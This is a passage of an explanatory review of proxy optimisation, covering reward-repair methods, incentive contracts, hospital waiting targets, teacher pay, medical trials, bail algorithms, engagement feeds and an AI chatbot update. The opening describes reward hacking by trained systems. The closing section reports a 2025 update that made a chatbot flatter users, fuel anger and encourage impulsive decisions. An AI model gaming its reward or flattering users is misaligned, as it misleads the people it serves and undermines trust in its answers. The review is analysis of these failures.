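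*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates a similar process. Its method trains a system on the proxy, compares the system's behaviour with a reference policy's, and collects feedback on which is better. It then learns a correction to the proxy and trains again. Where the proxy got a comparison wrong, the method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one. This works best when proxies err by scoring behaviour too highly, much as the guarantee for quantilizers requires. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that proxies err this way in most cases in a well-known list of reward hacking examples. To allow for exceptions, the method gradually weakens this preference for lowering scores over successive rounds.

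Unlike a penalty for leaving the base policy, this method doesn't need a good reference policy, because it uses the reference only for contrast. On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, it matched or beat other ways of learning or repairing a reward, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. However, the comparisons came from a formula based on the true reward, with some randomness added, instead of from people. The method also has to try out a flawed policy before anyone can object to it. That does no harm in a simulator, but with a real epidemic or patient, some harm would happen before the proxy was corrected.

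## What happens when institutions pursue a measured target harder?

A government or company can push its staff harder towards a target by paying more for each unit of a measured result, or by sacking managers who miss the target. Economists have modelled when this should backfire, and a few studies have tested it on hospitals, teachers and patients.

### Paying for part of a job

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that when pay depends on something other than what the employer wants, even the best contract generally falls short of the ideal. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a simple version of the model.

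A worker puts effort a₁ into one task and a₂ into another. The true value of the work is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, while the measured result is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. Effort costs the worker ½a₁² + ½a₂², so each extra unit of effort on a task is harder than the last. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of the measured result, so b is the optimisation strength.

The worker adds effort to each task until another unit would cost more than the bonus it earns. This happens at a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. Pay only moves money from one side to the other, so the total value to both is the value of the work minus the cost of effort:

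total value = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2,

where f·g = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g|² = g₁² + g₂². If f·g is positive, total value peaks at b* = f·g/|g|² and returns to zero at 2b*. The break-even point is therefore at exactly twice the best bonus.

Suppose both tasks are equally valuable but the measure counts only the first, so f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0).

| Bonus | Effort on the measured task | Effort on the other task | Total value | |
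|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No incentive |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Peak |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Break-even point |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | |
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The loss at a bonus of 3 comes from overwork, because the third unit of effort costs the worker 2.5 and is worth only 1. Neglect of the second task doesn't explain the loss, since the worker neglects that task at every bonus, including zero. The value of the work before costs keeps rising with the bonus, so an employer who looked only at output would never notice that the value after costs had peaked.

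The best bonus achieves a fraction cos²θ of the ideal total value, where θ is the angle between f and g. In the example the angle is 45 degrees, so the best bonus achieves half of the ideal. If the angle is 90 degrees, no bonus does any good.

Gibbons uses the model to warn against choosing a measure because it correlates with true value. A division's earnings and its company's share price may move together because recessions hurt both, but managers paid for earnings still have no reason to invest for the long run. The choice should depend on whether the actions that raise the measure are valuable. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) treats a measure's usefulness as dependent on both its distortion and its risk. Risk matters because people dislike pay that depends on luck.

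Real incentive schemes have failed in the way the model suggests. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones. But Gibbons also mentions a company that switched from salaries to paying workers for each car windscreen they installed. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the scheme attracted productive workers. Installing windscreens is a narrow job that is easy to check, so counting installations left out little that mattered to the company.

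### When the best incentive is none

The worker in this model does nothing without a bonus, which is an easy baseline to beat. In *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) assume instead that workers are happy to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Up to that limit, they don't mind how they divide their time, so they follow the employer's wishes.

One of their examples is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the builder is content to work 40 hours for a fixed fee, and the value of the job is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. With 20 hours on each, the job is worth 400. If the owner adds even a tiny bonus for speed, the builder spends all 40 hours on speed and the job is worth nothing. A larger bonus would get the owner more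 hours of speed, but the job would still be worth nothing. The owner therefore does best to offer no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

This drop is so sudden because of two strong assumptions: the builder can freely swap one kind of work for the other, and no amount of speed makes up for a complete lack of care. Under weaker assumptions, a small bonus helps if the extra measured work is worth more than the unmeasured work it displaces. For example, if an hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, a small bonus for test scores does harm only if an hour of the other teaching is worth more than twice as much as an hour of test preparation. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, the bonus increases both.

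Employers can also change the job instead of the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) suggests that firms can hire managers who are biased towards whatever the firm measures badly, which offsets the bonus's incentive to neglect it.

Some companies seem to avoid strong incentives for the reasons Holmstrom and Milgrom give. In American fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of very similar company-owned branches typically got no explicit bonus. If the company had rewarded its managers for sales, they might have raised sales by neglecting the branch's long-term value.

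### Waiting-time targets in England

In 2000 the English government began setting strict limits on how long patients could wait for a planned hospital admission. The limit was 18 months in March 2001, and it fell by three months a year. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", the government published each hospital's results, could dismiss the managers of hospitals that did badly, and gave hospitals that did well more freedom.

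Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt this system. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) examines how waits changed in the two countries. Scotland still had a 12-month guarantee, but without strong sanctions, so the paper compares strict and weak pursuit of much the same proxy. The table, derived from the paper's estimates, gives the wait that 90% of treated patients did not exceed, by the year they joined the list.

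| Year | English limit at the end of the year | Wait in England (days) | Wait in Scotland (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997/98 | 18 months | 290 | 177 |
| 1998/99 | 18 months | 253 | 156 |
| 1999/2000 | 18 months | 251 | 172 |
| 2000/01 | 18 months | 256 | 186 |
| 2001/02 | 15 months | 270 | 190 |
| 2002/03 | 12 months | 259 | 214 |
| 2003/04 | 9 months | 217 | 214 |

Propper and colleagues, who leave out 1999/2000 as a transition year, estimate that the policy shortened this wait by 55 days. About 21 of those days come from a fall in England, and the other 34 come from a rise in Scotland. Those 34 days count as a benefit of the targets only if English waits would otherwise have risen as well. The average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, but patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer.

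The same researchers found in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007) that the share of people on the list who had waited over a year fell by nearly 60% relative to Scotland. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) studied the same policy with Wales as the comparison and also found that the targets reduced waits.

English hospitals don't seem to have achieved this by neglecting other patients. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, and neither emergency admissions nor the length of hospital stays changed noticeably. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from a typical rate of 1.7%. The targets probably didn't cause this fall, because death rates were no higher or lower than usual at the English hospitals that were under more pressure from them.

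Hospitals manipulated the waiting lists to some extent. They could suspend patients who were not ready for treatment, or remove them altogether, and neither group counted towards the target. When the share of a hospital's patients about to breach the limit rose by one percentage point, the hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter but also suspended or removed about 22 more. Propper and colleagues think this was either better management of the lists or too rare to affect the overall results. They acknowledge that their measures would miss patients who got worse while suspended or who never got treatment.

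*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes harm that averages can hide. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards the target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could see them within four hours of letting them in. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to meet the eight-minute target.

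Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because no one audited the figures systematically. Patient surveys provide a partial check on the figures for emergency departments. In 2002/03, when most hospitals reported that they saw 90% of patients within four hours, only 69% of patients said they were seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96%, and the patients' figure had risen to 77%. The official figures were too high in both years, but patients did report a real improvement.

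The comparison with Scotland stops at the nine-month limit. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* reports that the limit then fell to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. There is no sign that tightening the target as far as nine months made patients worse off on average, though it clearly harmed some individuals.

### Paying teachers for test scores

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a trial in 100 schools in western Kenya. A charity chose 50 of the schools at random for a prize scheme. For two years, teachers in those schools could win goods worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their school did well in the district exams or improved the most. To stop schools from keeping weak pupils out of the exams, the charity gave a very low score to any pupil who missed one.

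Schools in the scheme scored much higher on the formula that determined the prizes, but two-thirds of the gain came from more pupils sitting the exams. Scores on those exams also rose. On separate exams not linked to the prizes, the gains were small and could have been due to chance. Pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests they had learned how to take tests.

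Teachers were absent about 20% of the time, and the prizes didn't change that. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they set more homework because of the scheme, but their pupils reported no difference from other schools. The number of test preparation sessions did increase. The gains on the prize formula disappeared after the scheme ended.

The research centre J-PAL calculated that, in the scheme's second year, each $100 spent raised test scores by a total of 6.29 standard deviations across pupils. That could have looked like a bargain to someone who considered only the scores, but J-PAL also found no long-run effect on them. The trial doesn't show that pupils ended up worse off than those in the other schools. They seem to have learned about as much and had more practice at exams, so the main loss may have been the money and the teachers' time.

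A trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had better results. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, tested bonuses in government-run rural primary schools. The bonuses averaged 3% of annual pay and depended on how much pupils improved in tests that outsiders administered. An early report, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, reported gains over ordinary schools of 0.19 and 0.12 standard deviations in the two subjects tested.

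Muralidharan and Sundararaman report that pupils also did better in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus, the opposite of what we would expect if teachers had neglected those subjects. PDEL's *Teacher Performance Pay*, a summary of the trial, mentions no evidence of gaming.

The Indian trial also randomly chose some schools to receive an extra teacher or a grant for materials instead of bonuses. Scores rose in these schools too, but the bonuses were three times as cost-effective. The bonuses therefore did better than a realistic alternative, as well as better than doing nothing.

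It isn't clear why the results were so different. The Kenyan exams were mostly multiple choice, which is easy to coach for, and the prizes went to whole schools. In India, after two years, bonuses for individual teachers had worked better than bonuses for whole schools. But the trials also differed in their pupils, teachers and tests, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. In both trials, teachers' ordinary incentives were weak to begin with, which leaves more room for a crude target to help.

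### Three medical trials

Medical trials can separate the effects of pursuing a proxy from those of gaming it, because a patient's heart can't deliberately produce better readings. They also count deaths, which are much closer to true utility than a test score is.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which reported its main results in 1991, studied heart attack survivors whose hearts often produced extra beats. Such people were more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had been prescribing drugs to suppress the beats. Every participant first took a drug to test whether it suppressed their extra beats. Those for whom it did were then randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a placebo.

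The ACCORD trial (2008) tested how far doctors should lower blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. It measured HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. One group aimed for less than 6%, and the other for 7% to 7.9%. SPRINT (2015) compared systolic blood pressure targets of below 120 and below 140 in people at high risk of heart disease who did not have diabetes. Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a reading.

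| Trial | Harder pursuit of the proxy | Comparison | Deaths with harder pursuit | Deaths in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Drugs to suppress extra heartbeats | Placebo | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| ACCORD | HbA1c below 6% | HbA1c of 7% to 7.9% | 257 of 5,128 (5.0%) | 203 of 5,123 (4.0%) |
| SPRINT | Systolic pressure below 120 | Systolic pressure below 140 | 155 of 4,678 (3.3%) | 210 of 4,683 (4.5%) |

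In CAST, suppressing extra heartbeats, the proxy, was worse than no treatment. Extra beats are a sign of a damaged heart, but suppressing them doesn't repair the damage, and these drugs can themselves set off fatal rhythms. This is the causal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, in which a proxy predicts an outcome until someone intervenes on the proxy. The usual doses were enough to more than double the death rate in patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the harm didn't depend on pushing the proxy to an extreme.

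ACCORD is harder to explain, because high blood sugar does cause harm, for example to the eyes and kidneys. But doctors had to use more drugs and insulin to get patients' blood sugar close to normal. Patients in the intensive group were three times as likely to need medical help for dangerously low blood sugar, and twice as likely to gain more than 10 kilograms. They had fewer non-fatal heart attacks but more deaths, and researchers have not established what caused the extra deaths.

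The extra deaths in ACCORD may have depended more on how hard doctors pushed to lower blood sugar, or on the methods they used, than on the level they reached. Later analysis of the trial's data found that these deaths were concentrated among patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. Another trial, ADVANCE, lowered average HbA1c to about the same level as ACCORD's intensive group, but more slowly, and found no increase in deaths.

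In SPRINT, aiming for lower blood pressure saved lives. High blood pressure damages the heart and arteries directly, and doctors have several kinds of drugs that lower it with tolerable side effects. The intensive group had more fainting, kidney injury and dangerously low blood pressure, but the benefits outweighed these harms. The ordinary target of 140 was too high for these patients. However, SPRINT tested only two targets, so it doesn't show that 100 would be better still.

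The best target can also depend on the patient. ACCORD tested the same two blood pressure targets as SPRINT in patients with diabetes, and found no clear difference in deaths or in its main measure of heart attacks and strokes. But BPROAD, a much larger 2024 trial in China, found that the lower target prevented heart attacks and strokes in people with diabetes, so ACCORD may have been too small to detect the benefit.

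### Is proxy failure inherent?

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) propose that a single mechanism connects failures in economics, neuroscience and ecology. Rewarding people, or selecting anything, by an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. They call the result proxy failure and describe it as an inherent risk in systems that pursue goals.

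The Kenyan exams and the ambulance times both fit this description well. In Kenya, scores rose on the rewarded exams with little sign of wider learning. But a proxy can become less accurate while the outcome improves, as patient surveys from English emergency departments suggest. John and colleagues note that the failure is often partial. Their claim is about a tendency, so it can be true even if most targets do more good than harm.

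It doesn't explain CAST, where the link between irregular heartbeats and death broke down without any pressure from competition or gaming. SPRINT doesn't contradict it either, because that pressure could still appear later. For example, if companies chose new drugs only by how much they lower blood pressure, they might end up with drugs that lower it without preventing heart attacks.

Philosophers and scientists have debated the claim in published commentaries. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, objects that John and colleagues' account isn't fully general. Pernu argues that proxy failure can be understood as a feature of every adaptive control system, and that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how broadly one looks at the system. For example, when a hospital manager removes patients from a waiting list to meet a target, the proxy succeeds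 for the manager but fails for the patients.

This is a fair objection to calling something a failure without saying for whom, but it is weaker once we decide whose interests count. If true utility is the patients' health, the lost eyesight was a failure regardless of its effect on the hospital's rating.

### Institutions without hard targets

Institutions that don't pursue a target hard still need some way to decide what to do. Scottish hospitals had their own waiting-time guarantee, but managers faced little pressure to meet it while long waits got longer. Bevan and Hood accept that the practical alternatives to England's system, such as special grants or direct government orders, have long had problems too.

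Good intentions are not enough either. In the 1990s, very high numbers of children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Bevan and Hood use the hospital as an example of "honest triers", who share the government's goals and don't manipulate their figures, but don't draw attention to their failures. Better measurement might have exposed the problem sooner, but the later system of targets would not have, because those deaths would not have affected the hospital's rating.

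Some employers combine a target with the judgement of people who know the work. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, pays workers for each piece they produce, but about half their pay is a bonus based on their supervisor's ratings of their cooperation, innovation and dependability. The ratings cover some of what the piece count misses. They are still a proxy, since supervisors see only part of what workers do and may have favourites. Workers also can't go to court to enforce a promise of a fair rating. Gibbons points out that such arrangements last only while each side values its reputation more than what it would gain by breaking the agreement.

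## How do optimised systems compare with the people and rules they replace?

Lincoln Electric uses its supervisors' judgement alongside a piece count. Elsewhere, software now does much of the judging by ranking defendants, patients or social media posts by a number it predicts. Researchers have compared some of these systems directly with the people or rules they replace. The results depend partly on the measure used for the comparison, which is often another proxy.

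### Judges and a model

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied these decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). The law there required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court. The researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

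The judges' decisions conflicted most with the model's predictions for the defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

This doesn't yet show that the judges made mistakes, because they might have known the risk and still thought jail was worse. It is also hard to say how the model would have done in the judges' place, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which the data don't record, and jail every young defendant who has one. The young defendants they release will then be safer than young defendants in general, so a model that learns only from released defendants will underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

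Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using differences between judges. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. Kleinberg and colleagues start with the people the most lenient judges released, and work out what would have happened if the court had also jailed those with the highest predicted risk. This requires no guesses about what people in jail would have done if released, because the data include what everyone in the starting group did.

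| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Extra people jailed (percentage points) | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| The model, jailing as many people | 6.6 | 20.1% |
| The model, aiming for the same fall | 2.8 | 9.9% |

The method could still give misleading results if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risks missing from the data. If so, the people they released should have missed court less often than similar people released by stricter judges, but Kleinberg and colleagues found no such difference.

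Using the model for every decision would release some people whom judges jailed, so estimating its effect requires an assumption about how those people would have behaved. If they had behaved like released defendants with similar records, the model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court, the gains shrink to about 14% and 19%. Some gains remain because most of them come from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released, and the data show how those people behaved.

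The model also did better under the same approach in data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where the outcome measured was a missed court date or a new arrest. Using the model could reduce missed dates and arrests together by 18.8% without jailing more people.

The judges in New York already had recommendations from a six-item checklist, whose items included whether the defendant had a phone and a local address. The baseline was therefore a judge with a crude prediction tool, though judges seem to have given it little weight.

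Part of the judges' problem was inconsistency. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to imitate the judges' decisions, without data on who had missed court. When this model chose the extra people to jail in the comparison above, missed court dates fell by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% when the judges chose. The judges had more information about each case than the model did, but they seem to have reacted to details that didn't help them predict what a defendant would do. So some of the gain from using a model might come just from applying the judges' own standards consistently, without optimising anything new.

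### Aims that the model leaves out

A model can predict missed court dates better than judges and still make worse decisions if the judges also have other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow task there. A judge who sentences a convicted person also has to consider punishment, deterrence and remorse, so predicting reoffending more accurately wouldn't show that a model could choose better sentences.

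Even in bail cases, judges may care about violence, whatever the law requires. A model that ranked people only by their risk of missing court could release violent people who always turn up, but in these data it mostly wouldn't, because the two risks are correlated. With the same number of people in jail, the model would reduce arrests of released defendants by 11.1%, and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%.

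A model trained instead to predict arrests for murder, rape and robbery could reduce those arrests by 57.3%, and would still beat the judges on missed court dates. So someone who cared mostly about violence would do better with the court-date model than with the judges, but would miss most of the improvement possible with the violence model.

Judges may also care about racial equality. Under the judges' decisions, 88.9% of the people in jail belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. The model would raise this to 90.1%, but Kleinberg and colleagues could prevent any increase with almost no loss in performance. A model can be adjusted in this way only for aims that someone has thought of and can measure. The study's data had nothing on defendants' jobs or families, for example. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, reports that the gains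 in the published version of the study hold up when the analysis allows for concern about employment and marriage.

Kleinberg and colleagues use a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia as indirect evidence about other aims. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the advice. But judges can have other reasons to follow advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election become much more likely to follow a recommendation to jail a high-risk defendant just before the vote. The judges return to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changes, so they seem to be protecting themselves more than learning.

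New York's more recent experience is also ambiguous. According to the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025), a research group at John Jay College, the city's new tool calculates how likely people are to return to court. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the tool recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that recommendation about half the time for non-violent felonies, but less than a third of the time for violent ones. They may have been trying to prevent violence, which the tool doesn't predict, or repeating the mistake seen in the earlier data of giving too much weight to the current charge.

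The outcome measures are imperfect. Missed court dates count defendants who forgot a hearing the same as those who fled. Arrests leave out unreported crimes and depend partly on where police spend their time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies that use missed court dates, which depend less on policing. Although this makes missed court dates a more reliable measurement, it doesn't make them a better measure of what the public wants from bail.

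### Bail tools in real courtrooms

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what would happen if judges always followed the model. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how a judge used the Public Safety Assessment in practice. The assessment is a simple score based on age and roughly eight facts about charges and criminal history, and it feeds into a recommendation about whether to require cash bail. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

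Seeing the tool's recommendation made the judge agree with it only about 6 percentage points more often, and the judge's decisions became no more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool on its own would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, and would have made significantly more errors overall about new violent crime.

The Wisconsin and New York comparisons measure performance differently, which may be why their results seem to conflict. For New York, Kleinberg and colleagues compare the model with judges who jail the same number of people. The Wisconsin comparison counts the two kinds of error equally, which favours requiring cash bail less often. Without seeing the tool's advice, the judge required cash bail in 25% of cases, while the tool recommended it in 36%. Suppose 5% of defendants would commit a new violent crime if released without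 bail, which is about the share who were arrested for one. At these rates, even if the tool flagged all of them, it would be wrong about 31% of defendants, while a judge who caught them all would be wrong about 20%. A rule that never required cash bail would be wrong about only 5%.

So the tool was too harsh by this measure, but it might still have ranked defendants by risk as well as the judge did. Someone who thinks a violent crime is much worse than an unnecessary demand for bail would also weigh the errors differently. The tool is also much cruder than the New York model, so its failure is weak evidence about what a better model could do.

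Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in another US city who could overrule an algorithm's advice. They compared each judge with how the algorithm would have done if it released the same share of people. When they overruled it, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct well. These explanations are tentative because the study covered only 62 judges.

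A court could therefore do better than either the algorithm or its judges alone if it let only the best judges overrule the advice. The economist Ashesh Rambachan's analysis of the New York data, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, supports a similar mixture. Rambachan makes weaker assumptions about what judges want than Kleinberg and colleagues do, and still finds an improvement from replacing judges' decisions only where they make systematic mistakes. Whether to replace all of their decisions depends on how one values the outcomes.

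Advice can also change decisions for reasons other than the information it contains. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40% in borderline cases. So the wording of a tool's advice can matter as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

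### Health costs as a proxy for need

In the bail studies, the target was close to what judges were legally supposed to predict. American health systems used a much worse target to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm meant to find patients with complex health needs. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

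Sicker patients often cost more to treat. But Black patients in the United States have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick White patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same predicted-cost score. Removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, about 29 in every 100 would go to different patients.

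SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias* notes that the algorithm predicted costs accurately, which was the task its designers had set. A better cost model would therefore not have solved the problem, and might have learned the difference in spending even more precisely. The proxy was already wrong about ordinary patients, unlike in the over-optimisation of language models, where a proxy works well at first and fails when developers optimise it too far.

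The finding is a strong reason to stop using cost as the target, but a weaker reason to go back to letting doctors choose without an algorithm, because the 46.5% figure describes an algorithm without the disparity, not doctors working alone. Doctors might notice illness that spending records miss, but they are also less likely to notice a patient who struggles to get an appointment. Judging whether the original algorithm was worse than no algorithm would require knowing which patients doctors would have chosen without it.

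Measures of illness are imperfect too. Obermeyer and colleagues use signs such as active chronic conditions, which usually enter a patient's record only after a diagnosis. If Black patients are less likely to be diagnosed, these measures might understate how much sicker they are, and the algorithm's true disparity would then be larger than the estimate.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media platforms used to show people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Most now rank posts by how likely users are to like, share or reply to them. Companies can measure this engagement easily, but it is only a proxy for whether people value what they see.

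*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking showed users more emotional posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said this made them feel worse about their opponents. They also didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose.

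More recently, researchers built their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller platform that lets outsiders do this, and randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that, compared with a chronological feed, an engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People with the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly.

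One explanation is that people react most to posts they dislike. Researchers at Stanford University (2026) found that X (formerly Twitter) was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. According to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, the algorithm seems to learn a lot from replies, which are rarer than other kinds of engagement. Someone who replies angrily to a post may then see more posts like it.

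Engagement ranking does increase engagement. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. The table gives the effects of changing feeds in standard deviations, with statistically significant effects in bold.

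| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

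The algorithm made people use X more and shifted some of their political opinions, but it had no clear effect on their wellbeing or on hostility between the parties. Which feed is better therefore depends on the measure, since the algorithm produces more engagement, the chronological feed shows people fewer hostile posts, and neither is clearly better for wellbeing. Whether the shift in opinion is harmful depends on a person's politics, or on whether they object to a company's software influencing political opinions at all.

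Exposure to angry posts is itself a proxy for harm, and some angry posts are worth reading. Evidence that engagement ranking makes people less happy or more hostile to each other would strengthen the case against it. The X experiment found neither effect over seven weeks, but such effects might build up over years.

### The chronological feed as a baseline

A chronological feed is a biased baseline, even though it optimises nothing. It gives the most space to whoever posts most often, and on Bluesky a small number of extreme users wrote a disproportionate share of the toxic posts. People can also miss good posts that appear while they are asleep.

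A chronological feed depends on which accounts people follow, and an algorithm may have influenced those choices. On X, people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that if these people had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

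This could explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little. It may also explain an earlier result from the 2020 election, when researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. The experiment tested turning the algorithm off after years of use, so it doesn't show what people's opinions would have been if the platforms had never used one.

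Other explanations are possible. People who had chosen X's chronological feed may have been unusual in ways the researchers didn't measure, and platforms differ. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right, even a randomised trial can underestimate an algorithm's effects if it only tests switching the algorithm off.

Platforms also have alternatives to both feeds. The third feed in the Bluesky experiment showed fewer posts from people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones. It exposed people to less outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. Like the engagement feed, it optimises for a proxy, which is its designers' idea of constructive conversation. So the experiment supports changing the proxy at least as much as abandoning ranking.

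Another option is to ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues found that ranking Twitter posts by users' answers reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but might have reinforced echo chambers by showing people fewer posts from the other side. Pandey and Milli, two members of the team, point out that they had only twenty tweets per user to rank, ten of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had included more of them.

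What people say they want is still a proxy for what is good for them. Someone might ask for serious news because they want to be the kind of person who reads it, or ask never to see opponents' arguments, including one that would have changed their mind. But people can at least say that they regret clicking on something, while an engagement algorithm counts the click as a success.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

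In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them separately was not enough. This resembles the problem of the second best, where the effect of one change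 depends on what else is in place.

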